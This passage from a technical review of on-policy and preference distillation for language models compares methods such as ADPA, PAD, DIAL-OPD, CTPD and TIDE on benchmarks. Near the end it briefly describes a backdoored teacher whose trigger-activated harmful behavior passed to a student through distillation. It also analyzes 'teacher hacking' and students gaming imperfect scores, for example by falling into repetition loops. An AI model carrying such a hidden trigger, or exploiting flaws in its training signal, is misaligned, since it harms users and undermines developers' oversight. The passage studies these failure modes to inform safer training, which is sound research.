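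The other two cases are also less favorable to ADPA than they look. No practical method tries every continuation. Reinforcement learning samples some and averages the results, which is slow but takes far fewer than 10<sup>450</sup> tries. The token-level rewards in the experiment were the same log-ratios that ADPA uses as advantages. The two teachers produce them for the whole vocabulary in one pass each, so the tokens don't have to be tried one by one.

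### What only the finished answer shows

A token's score depends on the text before it and not on what the student actually writes next, whereas someone who judges the finished answer can take both into account.

Suppose a student writes 20 sentences of medical advice without mentioning a dangerous drug interaction. A reader would object to the omission, but token scores spread the penalty across 20 good sentences. If the teacher had a 10% chance of raising the interaction at the start of each sentence, it would omit the warning from only about 12% of its own answers. A student that never raises it but otherwise agrees with the teacher would score about −0.1 at the opening of each sentence, for a substantial total of −2.1. Sampled-token distillation can't reward the missing warning directly because the student never writes it, though distribution-level scores can.

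Token labels can also penalize the wrong part of an inconsistent answer. If an answer first gives a train journey as three hours and later as two, a teacher model without the correct time may penalize the second figure for contradicting the first, even when the second is right. A whole-answer judge can mark the answer down for inconsistency without identifying which figure is wrong.

*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) likewise notes that judging whether an answer is useful often requires context. Its method keeps a reward model's score for the complete answer and uses the reward model's gradient to divide the credit among the answer's tokens. A token gets more credit if reinforcing it would move the student toward a higher score. The method relies on a local approximation to estimate this.

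### Making whole-answer labels finer

A whole-answer label doesn't have to be a bare winner. Gu and colleagues designed Preference-Aligned Distillation (PAD) to convey how strongly the teacher prefers one answer to another:

1. The student writes four answers to a prompt, with a high temperature setting for variety.
2. The teacher scores each answer by its average log-probability per token. It also reads the four answers as options in a multiple-choice question, and the log-probability of choosing each option makes up 80% of the final score.
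3. A formula that extends the Bradley-Terry model to longer lists turns the scores into a probability for each of the 24 possible rankings.
4. The student's own average log-probabilities give it a second set of 24 probabilities, and training brings the two sets closer together.

With two answers, the last two steps reduce to the Bradley-Terry model, with the score difference multiplied by 10. A difference of 0.23 gives probabilities of 0.91 and 0.09, while a difference of 0.02 gives 0.55 and 0.45. With four answers, three score differences determine the probabilities of all 24 rankings, so the teacher still supplies far fewer numbers than with token labels.

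Gu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma student with a 9-billion teacher, and a 3-billion Llama student with an 8-billion teacher. These are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a 70-billion Llama model as the judge:

| Training | Gemma student | Llama student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 27.8% |
| Standard distillation | 41.7% | 29.1% |
| MiniLLM | 43.0% | 30.1% |
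| DPO | 43.8% | 31.4% |
| PAD with a single ranking | 46.1% | 32.7% |
| PAD with probabilities | 49.6% | 33.6% |
| Teacher | 55.3% | 37.0% |

The three methods that use preferences between whole answers did better than standard distillation and MiniLLM, which copy the teacher's next-token distributions, so finer labels aren't automatically better. This comparison doesn't test ADPA's signal, however, because neither standard distillation nor MiniLLM isolates what preference tuning changed.

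Most of PAD's gain on the Gemma student came from the multiple-choice question. Without it, the version with probabilities scored 41.6%, below DPO, and the version with a single ranking scored 40.4%. Adding the question raised the score of the version with probabilities by 8.0 points. Switching from a single ranking to probabilities added only 3.5 points with the question and 1.2 without it. The same teacher therefore gave much more useful labels when it compared complete answers than when Gu and colleagues averaged its token log-probabilities. They suggest using only the multiple-choice question where a small loss in performance is acceptable.

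Whole-answer scores also work when the teacher and student split text into different tokens. With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model as its teacher, the Llama student reached 52.0% with PAD and 49.4% with DPO. Changing the teacher made far more difference than switching from DPO to PAD.

### Should every token count?

Token-level training usually uses every token in an answer, but some tokens' scores may do more harm than good. In *DIAL-OPD*, Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and a 0.6-billion-parameter student. The student scored 30.2% on MATH-500, a set of math problems, after ordinary sampled-token distillation, and 38.4% when the trainer used a random 80% of the tokens in each answer. Random selections of between 40% and 90% of the tokens all beat using every token.

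Zhao and colleagues suggest that a small student can't absorb so many noisy signals. This is an odd explanation, because selecting tokens at random makes the update noisier and leaves its average almost unchanged. The benefit was also much smaller for a 4-billion-parameter student, which scored 72.6% with a random 30% of tokens and 71.2% with all of them. In the main experiments, even the small student did worse with random selection, averaging 17.5% over seven math benchmarks with a random 40% of tokens and 19.4% with all of them.

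There is better evidence that particular tokens do harm. The score depends only on the ratio of the two models' probabilities. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.08 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the score is log 10, or about 2.3. It is the same if the probabilities are 0.0001 and 0.001, though neither model is likely to write that token. ADPA has the same weakness with rare tokens. Zhao and colleagues call a token "low-low" when both models give it a probability of 1% or less. When they kept only the 10% of tokens with the largest scores, positive or negative, about a fifth were low-low, but these made up half of the total absolute score. Replacing them with the tokens that had the next-largest scores raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 25.6% to 38.4%. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped less.

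DIAL-OPD therefore ranks tokens by a mixture of two measures of disagreement:

$$s = |r|^{1-\eta}\,|q-\pi|^{\eta}$$

Here *r* is the usual log-ratio score, and *q* and π are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the written token. η controls how much the difference in probability counts. The two tokens in the example above tie at η = 0 and get 0.72 and 0.0009 at η = 1. The trainer keeps the highest-ranked tokens in each answer and applies the ordinary distillation loss to them. The other tokens remain as context.

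With 40% of the tokens and η = 1, the 0.6-billion-parameter student averaged 24.7% on the seven benchmarks, up from 19.4% with ordinary distillation. In one setting, a student solved 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems (26.7%) at least once in 16 attempts, up from 4 (13.3%). However, PowerOPD, which trains on every token but limits the rewards of low-low ones, averaged 23.8% with the same 0.6-billion-parameter student and teacher. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from reducing the influence of bad scores rather than from training on fewer tokens.

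All of these tests used math problems. In open-ended writing, a sentence may have dozens of good continuations, so a good word can easily have a probability below 1% under both models. A strict cutoff could also discard the small penalties that are the only sign of a missing drug warning.

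## Why can a stronger teacher fail to improve a student?

In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues trained the same student with each of two teachers. The student was R1-Distill-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on text from its much larger R1 reasoning model. One teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was the student after further training with reinforcement learning. The other, R1-Distill-7B, came from the same family as the student but was more than four times its size, and it scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B. The student closed more than 80% of the gap to JustRL-1.5B when trained with it, but gained nothing from R1-Distill-7B.

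They repeated the comparison with larger models, then reversed it by making JustRL-1.5B the student. All the runs used on-policy distillation on math problems.

| Student | Teacher | How the teacher differs from the student | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | Further reinforcement learning | Closed over 80% of the gap |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | Larger, same family | No improvement |
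| R1-Distill-7B | Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | Further reinforcement learning | Improved |
| R1-Distill-7B | R1-Distill-14B | Larger, same family | Little improvement |
| JustRL-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | The student before reinforcement learning | Fell to its old level |
| JustRL-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | Larger and slightly stronger | Fell to about the same level |

The student's decline with the weaker teacher is expected, since on-policy distillation penalizes anything the student learned from reinforcement learning that the teacher wouldn't generate. The last row is more surprising because the student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning, even though a perfect copy of the 7-billion-parameter teacher would have scored slightly higher than the student did before distillation.

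Li and colleagues conclude that the two teachers, despite their difference in size, give nearly identical probabilities on the text this student writes. But the student's final scores would look the same if the teachers differed in ways that a 1.5-billion-parameter model can't reproduce. When R1-Distill-1.5B trained on the 7-billion-parameter teacher, the two models continued to disagree on the tokens with the most extreme scores. The larger model therefore offered a different training signal on at least some tokens, and the student didn't learn it.

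### Compatible habits and new knowledge

Li and colleagues propose that on-policy distillation works when the two models reason in compatible ways and the teacher has capabilities that the student's training didn't cover.

To test compatibility, researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a student with no instruction tuning, with each of two 4-billion-parameter teachers. One teacher was the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B. The researchers made the other by applying reinforcement learning directly to Qwen3-4B-Base, and expected it to reason more like the student. This second teacher did slightly worse on the benchmarks but produced the better student. Later in training, the two students agreed with their teachers to a similar degree, but the difference in accuracy remained.

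However, only the teacher that worked better had been trained on the same set of about 17,000 math prompts that the researchers used for distillation. In a separate experiment with that teacher and student, those prompts gave better results than other math problems. Some of the teacher's advantage may therefore come from familiar prompts rather than compatible reasoning.

One experiment tested whether a teacher must offer new knowledge. It compared larger teachers trained by the same process as the student with versions of those teachers that had received more reinforcement learning. In both the DeepSeek and Qwen families, students gained more from the further-trained teachers. Those teachers scored higher, so their students had more to gain, but the students also closed a larger share of the gap between their own scores and their teacher's.

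The idea is plausible but hard to apply in advance, because Li and colleagues infer whether a teacher has new knowledge from its training history rather than measuring it directly. A preference-tuned teacher would presumably offer something new to a student that had never seen the preference data, and less to one that had already trained on the same pairs. This prediction is a guess, since their experiments are all on math.

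Incompatible habits are easier to fix. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B became a much better teacher when the student first trained on 200,000 of its answers and then switched to on-policy distillation, though the comparison student skipped the first stage and so trained on far less of the teacher's output overall. Prompt wording also matters. When Li and colleagues used the instructions from JustRL-1.5B's training, that model's student closed about 85% of the gap instead of about 80%.

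### What the overlap between two models shows

The main measure of compatibility in these experiments is the *overlap ratio*. At each position, the researchers list the student's *k* most likely tokens and the teacher's, then compute the share that appears on both lists:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|\text{top-}k(\pi) \cap \text{top-}k(q)|}{k}$$

In the successful run with JustRL-1.5B, the average overlap rose from about 72% to more than 91%, or from about 11.5 shared tokens to 14.6 with *k* = 16. In the failed run with the 7-billion-parameter teacher, the overlap hardly changed.

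Two models can have a high overlap even when they rank different tokens first. In the earlier three-token example, the student ranks "clear" first and the aligned teacher ranks "mixed" first, but with *k* = 2 the overlap is 100% because both tokens are on both lists.

The shared tokens, those on both models' lists, carried 97% to 99% of each model's probability throughout the successful run, so the tokens that joined them were mostly ones neither model was likely to write. Most of the learning seems to consist of moving probability among tokens that were already shared. When Li and colleagues trained only on the shared tokens, the student did about as well as with its full top 16. Training only on tokens that appeared on just one list worked much less well.

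Rising overlap is a useful sign of a student's progress, but it isn't a reliable way to compare students. In the experiment with familiar prompts, the better student had lower overlap throughout training, with more of its probability on fewer shared tokens.

KL divergence can also be misleading, because a student can evidently get closer to its teacher without getting better at the task. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five versions of on-policy distillation by training on math problems that the student currently failed. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations, though the divergence from the teacher kept falling in most of them. The same software raised accuracy by 4.6 points when training wasn't concentrated on failures. Problems that the student always gets wrong may be poor training material, since they could produce many prefixes where the teacher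 simply continues the student's mistake, as in the frying-pan example.

### Informative scores that the student can't use

The 7-billion-parameter teacher failed even though its scores separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as JustRL-1.5B's did. Li and colleagues tested this by averaging each teacher's token scores over whole answers by R1-Distill-1.5B. They report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher average score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score would get 0.5 and a perfect one 1. JustRL-1.5B got 0.73 and the 7-billion-parameter teacher got 0.75.

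Li and colleagues suggest that the larger teacher's signals cancel out. Every token's score pushes on the same parameters. If one token pushes a parameter up by 5 and another pushes it down by 4.8, the net change is only 0.2, whereas three pushes of 1 in the same direction add up to 3. Late in training, the 7-billion-parameter teacher's scores on shared tokens were larger than those from JustRL-1.5B, yet the total update was smaller. This fits the explanation, but they didn't test it. Doing so would require measuring the direction of each token's push.

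The weak updates early in training have a simpler explanation. The loss started much lower with the 7-billion-parameter teacher than with JustRL-1.5B, so the student already agreed fairly closely with the larger teacher and had less to correct.

The AUROC also reflects which prefixes an answer passes through, and ordinary on-policy distillation barely uses this information. An answer's average score is high when it passes through prefixes where the two models agree, and right answers apparently do this more often. But ordinary distillation ignores the scores of later tokens when it trains the student on each token, so it doesn't steer the student toward such prefixes. The token scores could therefore separate finished answers well and still be a poor guide to the next token. This applies to both teachers, so it explains why a good AUROC doesn't guarantee success, but not why one teacher succeeded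 and the other failed.

### Why later tokens teach less

A teacher's scores also become less useful as the student's answer gets longer. Li and colleagues took student answers of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points, and had the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens of the student's text, the teacher's accuracy was 0.37 higher than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, the advantage was only 0.02. A teacher that can't recover from the mistakes in an answer is unlikely to show the student how to. The decline may be less steep for typical answers, since a student that writes 16,000 tokens has often already gone wrong.

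They also saw the effects in training. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, they tried six limits on answer length, from 500 to 15,000 tokens. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 worked best. The shortest answers gave the student too few scored tokens to learn quickly, while limits of 10,000 and 15,000 led to a collapse late in training. At 15,000, the student first became erratic near the end of its answers, and the problem then spread toward the beginning.

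*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a more direct test with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher. Training on only the first 30% of each answer's tokens worked at least as well as training on all of them, while training on only the last 30% taught the student almost nothing. Even with every token, the average reverse KL fell by only about 20% before the student stopped improving, so most of the disagreement with the teacher remained.

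The paper's remedy, IW-OPD, gives more weight to tokens that come before most of the disagreement. If *r<sub>k</sub>* is the usual score of token *k*, the weight of token *t* is

$$w_t = 1 + \gamma\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{k<t}|r_k|}{\sum_{k<T}|r_k|}\right)$$

With the default γ of 0.5, the first token has a weight of 1.5 and the last has a weight of 1. A token that comes after 80% of the answer's total disagreement has a weight of 1.1. The weights therefore fall quickly if the student diverges from the teacher early, and slowly if it stays close.

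The theory behind these weights assumes that training can move the student only a short distance, so it should focus on prefixes the teacher might have written. Under this theory, each prefix's weight would be the ratio of the teacher's probability for it to the student's, raised to some power. In practice, powers of 1 and 0.1 badly damaged training, while 0.01 and 0.001 only roughly matched the standard method. The working formula keeps the general idea but is mostly an engineering choice.

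IW-OPD mainly speeds up learning. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student, it scored 49.3% on AIME 2025 after ten training steps, compared with 42.4% for the standard method. By the end of training, the scores were 49.7% and 48.0%. Across all model pairs, the final gains averaged over five math and coding benchmarks were between 0.9 and 1.9 points.

Fu and colleagues also say training can fail because the teacher gives unreliable guidance on prefixes the student wrote. They report that their top-*k* method, described earlier, improves on sampled-token distillation by 19.8% across reasoning and agent tasks, though on math, ignoring problematic special tokens achieved most of the gain.

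A few extreme scores can also dominate an update. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it one in a million, the token's score is −11.5. *Stabilizing On-Policy Distillation for MLLM Reasoning with Global Normalization* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the batch's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. An extreme score raises the standard deviation, which shrinks the whole update. This normalization removed a large spike in the updates and raised average results by 0.4 to 0.8 points. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes clipping the scores or compressing them on a logarithmic scale, and claims that this also reduces the harm from a large ability gap between teacher and student.

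Length is probably a smaller problem for preference training, because most chat answers are a few hundred tokens long, far below the lengths at which these math runs collapsed.

### When the two models split text differently

Token scores require the teacher and student to assign probabilities to the same pieces of text, but models from different families often split text differently. A Qwen model splits "120" into three tokens, "1", "2" and "0", while a Llama model keeps it as one. A Qwen teacher therefore has no single probability to compare with a Llama student's probability for "120".

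The solution is to compare longer pieces of text. Both models' tokens cover the same characters, so their boundaries sometimes coincide. The text between two shared boundaries is an *aligned span*, and a model's log-probability for the span is the sum of its own tokens' log-probabilities.

Nguyen, Phi and colleagues (2026), in *CTPD*, use aligned spans for preference training. Their student trains on recorded preference pairs with a DPO-style loss, in which each answer has the total

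$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i \log\frac{\pi(p_i \mid x, p_{<i})}{q_{\text{ref}}(p_i \mid x, p_{<i})}$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*-th aligned span. The reference model *q*<sub>ref</sub> is a teacher with only supervised fine-tuning, whereas ordinary DPO uses the student's own starting version. The weights *w<sub>i</sub>* come from two more copies of the teacher, one tuned with DPO and the other with the preferences reversed. If the DPO teacher gives a span a higher probability than the reversed teacher does, the span counts for more in a preferred answer and less in a rejected one. With the limits Nguyen and colleagues set, weights range from 0.61 to 4.48 in preferred answers and from 0.22 to 1.65 in rejected ones.

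Alignment matters because it lets the teacher give some parts of an answer more weight than others. If all the weights were equal, the log-probabilities of the spans would add up to that of the whole answer, which each model can compute with its own tokens, so the method wouldn't need alignment. The teacher would then contribute one number per pair, much as in TVKD.

With Qwen2.5-14B as the teacher and Llama-3.1-8B as the student, CTPD averaged 67.4 on six benchmarks, compared with 65.6 for DPO and 66.2 for TIS-DPO, an earlier method that also weights tokens. Nguyen and colleagues also tried using the student in place of the teacher for either the reference or the weights:

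| Source of the weights | Student as reference | Teacher as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 66.16 (TIS-DPO) | 65.88 |
| Teacher | 65.27 | 67.42 |

The teacher helped only when it provided both. Using it for only one did slightly worse than not using it at all. The two may really interact, but the differences are small and another training run could change the pattern. The benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning and math, so they don't show whether the student agrees more with the teacher's preferences.

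*Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar alignment to on-policy distillation. Its algorithm steps through the student's answer in both tokenizations and extends the shorter piece until the two match. It then divides the teacher's total log-probability for that piece among the student's tokens, in proportion to the student's log-probabilities.

For "120", the teacher's three tokens have log-probabilities of −1.81, −1.26 and −4.04, totaling about −7.12. The student's single token has −9.21, so its score is the difference, +2.09. Elsewhere, an ellipsis followed by a bracket is one token for the teacher, with a log-probability of −15.91, but two for the student. The student's tokens are assigned −7.56 and −8.35 of that total and score −0.63 and −0.70.

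Splitting an aligned piece's score between its two tokens is a convention, since the teacher doesn't score them separately. Every token in a piece gets a score of the same sign, so if only the second token is wrong, the first gets a penalty too. This matters little if the pieces are short. The method also scores only the tokens that the student wrote.

A Llama student with 8 billion parameters improved from an average of 35.1 to 40.7 across math, science and coding tests when Qwen3-8B was its teacher. Niu and colleagues compare this 5.6-point gain with a 5.5-point gain when the student and teacher share a tokenizer, and conclude that different tokenizers don't weaken the method. But the student that shared a tokenizer was a Qwen model that started at 52.6, so it had less room to improve. A fairer test would train the same student with and without the alignment step.

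### Is the student simply too small?

A small student may lack the capacity to represent what a large teacher knows, but the experiments with JustRL-1.5B show that this can't fully explain the failure. Reinforcement learning brought a 1.5-billion-parameter model almost to the 7-billion model's score, so a model of that size can do math at nearly that level. It couldn't reach that level by imitating the 7-billion model. A small model's size may limit how well it can copy a large one rather than how well it can perform.

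The most systematic evidence comes from a 2025 study of distillation by Busbridge and colleagues, which Song and Zheng summarize. It modeled how a student's prediction error depends on its size, the amount of training text and the teacher's own error. For a student of fixed size trained on a fixed amount of text, better teachers improved the student up to a point, then made it worse. With more training, a different teacher was best. A student's apparent lack of capacity can therefore be partly a lack of training. The study measured prediction error, not preferences, and small models may learn differently from the scores in on-policy distillation.

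The experiments on position bias provide a comparison for on-policy distillation. They trained three Qwen3 students with each of two teachers, using the standard method. These are average scores over three runs and five benchmarks:

| Student | Before training | 4B teacher (scores 58.4) | 30B teacher (scores 68.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 38.9 | 54.3 | 55.3 |
| 1.7B | 28.7 | 37.9 | 39.4 |
| 0.6B | 12.6 | 20.0 | 18.8 |

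The larger students did better with the stronger teacher, and the smallest did better with the weaker one. IW-OPD raised the smallest student's scores, but they were still higher with the weaker teacher (21.9) than with the stronger one (20.2). A capacity limit could explain this, but the 30-billion-parameter teacher also had less overlap with the students, so the comparison can't show whether the smallest student was too small or the teacher was too different from it.

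If capacity is the main problem, weaker teachers should produce better students at the smallest sizes, and this advantage should shrink or reverse as students grow. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) looks for this pattern in students that train on a teacher's written reasoning, and finds it on some tasks but not others. A developer therefore can't assume that a small student needs a weak teacher.

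Other work also suggests that the best teacher depends on the student. In *SOD* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter student that used tools did worse on average with a 14-billion teacher than with a 4-billion one under ordinary on-policy distillation. When *SOD* weighted each step of the student's work separately, the 14-billion teacher became the better choice. Since the student was the same size, the harm must have come at least partly from how the method used the teacher's scores. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares teachers by how well their signals align with what would help the student. On yes-or-no reading questions, an 8-billion teacher aligned best for a 1.7-billion student. For a 0.6-billion student, the best teacher was often the student itself after seeing a correct solution.

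A large gap in size doesn't always cause failure. Hao and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model that reads both images and text to teach three smaller models from its family. Ordinary on-policy distillation improved all of them:

| Student | Before | After | Share of the gap to the teacher closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 49.4 | 53.9 | 41% |
| 2B | 38.5 | 42.9 | 20% |
| 1B | 25.7 | 31.6 | 17% |

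The smallest student gained the most points but closed the smallest share of the gap. Niu and colleagues also improved a 7-billion-parameter student by 3.2 points with DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model whose text the student had already trained on.

Preference training shows a similar decline for smaller students. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, CTPD closed 26% of the gap between supervised fine-tuning and the teacher for the 8-billion-parameter student, but only 6% for a 1-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. ADPA+ also closed a smaller share of the gap for the smaller student. In both cases, the smaller student started much further behind its teacher, so an equal gain in points would have closed a smaller share. With CTPD, the 1-billion-parameter student also gained fewer points (1.9, compared with 2.9), but the two students had different teachers. *Distilling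 the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) describes the cause of such failures in on-policy distillation as underexplored.

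## Can a student learn the flaws in the teacher's scores?

A student that learns little from its teacher also picks up few of the teacher's mistakes. One that learns well may copy them, or drift toward text that the teacher scores too highly. What people want reaches the student only through a chain of approximations, and errors can enter at every link:

| Link | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| From what people want to the choices they record | People may misjudge an answer or prefer one that only sounds right |
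| From the recorded choices to the teacher | The teacher may learn the wording of good answers instead of what made them good |
| From the teacher to its scores on new text | The student may write text unlike anything in the teacher's training data |
| From the scores to the student | The student may keep fitting the scores after it has stopped improving |

The training loss measures only how well the student fits the teacher's scores, so a student that copies its teacher perfectly has a distillation loss of zero even though it reproduces all of the teacher's errors.

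### Scores that depend on wording

Token scores derived from DPO depend on how well the teacher generalizes from its preference pairs. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* tests this by comparing two kinds of reward model built from the same language model. An explicit reward model converts the language model's internal representation of an answer into a single number, while an implicit one uses the DPO score for the whole answer. The researchers trained both kinds on the same preference data, starting from six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and measured how often each ranked the preferred answer higher.

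The implicit models were usually less accurate than the explicit models on held-out answers of the same kind and on paraphrased or translated ones. On math and code, they did as well or better. They therefore seem to handle unfamiliar subjects better than unfamiliar wording.

The researchers trace this to how the two kinds of reward model learn. Two answers with the same meaning can have similar internal representations, so an explicit model that learns to reward one tends to reward the other. The implicit reward is a sum over particular tokens, so raising it for one answer may not raise it for an equivalent answer in different words, and may even lower it.

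The word "uncertain" could also follow the earlier prefix, "The evidence for this claim is". If tuning raises the probability of "mixed" from 0.30 to 0.60 and lowers that of "uncertain" from 0.10 to 0.06, then "uncertain" gets a score of −0.051 at β = 0.1. Readers who like "mixed" would probably like "uncertain" too, and an ideal teacher would have raised both.

The researchers also rule out the explanation that an implicit reward model has a harder job because it must be able to write good answers as well as recognize them. They used a puzzle that asks for a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. Checking such a route is much easier than finding one. On new puzzles, the implicit model ranked valid routes above invalid ones 99.3% of the time (98.0% for the explicit model), yet it never produced a valid route. This is possible because the score depends on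 the ratio of a route's probability after training to its probability before. If training raises that probability from one in a billion to three in a billion, the score rises clearly, but the model will still almost never write the route.

These experiments rank whole answers and don't train any students, so we can only infer how the flaws affect students. ADPA's teachers score the student's own answers, which are worded differently from the recorded ones, and implicit rewards seem weakest on such answers. Errors in the scores could therefore contribute to ADPA's decline at high preference weights.

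Methods that amplify the effect of preference tuning are more exposed to flaws in the teacher's scores than plain copying is. In the example, a student that copies the teacher writes "uncertain" 60% as often as the untuned teacher did. AlignDistil's target can apply the change twice, which multiplies the original probability by 0.36 before rescaling. A teacher can score paraphrases badly and still write good answers, so copying what it writes may be safer than amplifying what tuning changed.

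### Is reverse KL "unhackable"?

A student *hacks* a reward model when it finds text that gets a high score without being good. Thinking Machines calls reverse KL, the usual loss in on-policy distillation, "unhackable". It argues that a low reverse KL always corresponds to a high probability of desirable behavior "from the teacher model's point ...".

Under reverse KL, the claim is right about one kind of exploit, where the student puts all its probability on one token. The highest possible average score is zero, and the student reaches it only by matching the teacher. In the earlier three-token example, the aligned teacher writes "mixed" 60% of the time, so a student that always writes "mixed" gets a lower average score of log 0.6, or −0.51. But ADPA's preference term gives that student the highest possible score, so the claim doesn't extend to scores that measure what preference tuning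 changed.

The student is scored on how closely it matches the teacher, even where the teacher is wrong. If the teacher makes a false statement 90% of the time in some context, a student that does the same gets a perfect score there. Song and Zheng describe an extreme case in which researchers gave a teacher a harmful behavior triggered by something in the prompt. A student that didn't have the behavior learned it from distillation on prompts containing the trigger, while becoming better at refusing harmful requests that didn't contain the trigger.

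A teacher can assign a high probability to every next token in an answer that it would almost never generate itself. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) documents this in students that repeat themselves. On a fixed set of math prompts, the share of answers with repetitive loops rose from 16.8% before on-policy distillation to 48.4% after it. In one case, the student wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times. In another, it repeated "You are a helpful assistant" until the student and teacher ranked the same token first at every position and the median KL divergence between them was 0.0004.

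When Yu and colleagues put 16 repetitions into a prefix, the KL on the tokens that followed fell by a factor of 63. The teacher continued the pattern 93% of the time when given loops from the student's answers.

Yu and colleagues call this "student-induced teacher hacking". Ordinary on-policy distillation scores each token separately, so it doesn't reward the student for entering a loop, as the name suggests. If the student gives the token that starts a loop a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.002, that token scores −4.6, a heavy penalty. Another 2,000 tokens at a KL of 0.0004 per token add only 0.8 to the gap, so the average gap is about 0.003 per token. A genuine 300-token attempt might average 0.05 per token, for a total of 15.

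A developer who watches the average KL would conclude that the looping student is much closer to its teacher. The low KL explains why the student gets almost no correction inside a loop, but not why it enters more loops as training goes on. A version that counts future rewards would give the student an incentive to enter a loop, because the total penalty is 5.4 for the loop and 15 for the genuine attempt.

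The student also seems to learn little from positions where the models already agree. Yu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on only the 60% of positions where the models agreed most, and its average accuracy rose from 6.9% to 7.2%. Training instead on only the 20% where they disagreed most raised it to 14.6%. In *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026), the run with the highest task success ended up agreeing least with the teacher, though it also used about three times as many teacher tokens as the others.

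The remedy in *Mismatch Matters*, TIDE, trains only on positions with large disagreements. It replaces a negative score *a* with

$$h(a) = 2\left(e^{a/2} - 1\right)$$

which is close to *a* for small penalties but never falls below −2. A score of −11.5 becomes −1.99. TIDE also trains directly on the teacher's favorite tokens, including ones that the student almost never writes. It raised the student's accuracy to about 20% and cut the average answer from 22,395 tokens to 7,294. TIDE changes several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from avoiding loops.

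### An experiment with a known target

To find out whether a student is moving away from what its teacher was meant to approximate, researchers need to know what that target is. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, solved this by using a third model, the *oracle*, as the target. Its answers count as correct by definition. In the main experiment, the oracle had 3 billion parameters, the teacher 800 million and the student 250 million:

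1. The oracle wrote summaries for 25,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned both the teacher and the student on them.
2. The student learned to match the teacher's next-token distributions, using 200,000 prompts without oracle answers.
3. On held-out prompts, the researchers measured the student's distance from the teacher and its distance from the oracle.

They call it *teacher hacking* when the first distance falls while the second rises. In ordinary overfitting, the student would also stop getting closer to the teacher on held-out prompts.

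Teacher hacking appeared when the student trained for 50 passes on one fixed set of teacher-written answers. The student's distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose, while its distance from the teacher kept falling. This didn't happen when the teacher or the student wrote new answers for every batch. Tiapkin and colleagues saw the same pattern with reverse KL as with forward KL, so using reverse KL alone doesn't prevent teacher hacking.

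Cheaper changes to the data helped too:

- **More varied prompts.** The researchers kept the number of answers fixed but used a half or a fifth as many prompts, with several answers to each. The distance from the teacher hardly changed, but the distance from the oracle got worse. Variety made almost no difference in translation, perhaps because those prompts were all short sentences.
- **More answers per prompt.** Two or three teacher-written answers to each prompt reduced the effect.
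- **Some fresh text.** When the student wrote new answers for 10% of the batches, its distance from the oracle leveled off instead of rising. At 50%, the problem disappeared.
- **Fewer passes.** One to three passes over the fixed data did no visible harm.

The results also suggest a warning sign of hacking that doesn't require an oracle. Plotted against training time on logarithmic scales, the student's distance from the teacher fell in a straight line with fresh answers, but with fixed answers it departed from that line at about the time hacking began.

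The term "teacher hacking" may overstate the role of the teacher's flaws. Students trained on fresh data also moved closer to the teacher, but they moved closer to the oracle too. The damage therefore seems to come largely from reusing the same answers, and this effect is hard to separate from overfitting. With a 77-million-parameter student, the distance from the teacher stagnated in one run and rose slightly in another. Fresh data doesn't correct the teacher's flaws either, since a perfect copy of the teacher would be exactly as far from the oracle as the teacher is.

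The experiment used T5 models, which are small and old by current standards, and the students copied whole distributions instead of preference scores. Still, ADPA also trains on a fixed set of answers, so a developer should probably limit the number of passes over it. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) raises the same concern about reusing a teacher's stored scores, because any mistakes in them persist throughout training. Its method gives more weight to answers whose tokens become more likely when the student trains on problems the teacher can solve. This raised results on math and code by up to 2.7 points.

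Training on student-written text prevented hacking in the T5 experiments, but Yu and colleagues found loops in students that trained only on their own text. Length may explain the difference. Summaries and translated sentences leave little room for a loop, whereas the looping student's math answers averaged more than 20,000 tokens.

### Using right answers to filter the scores

In math and coding, a program can check whether an answer is right, but the teacher's token scores don't take this check into account. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports only marginal gains from simply adding a reward for right answers. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, adding it slightly lowered two students' averages, from 47.8 to 47.7 and from 20.9 to 20.5. Several methods instead use the check to choose which of the teacher's scores to trust.

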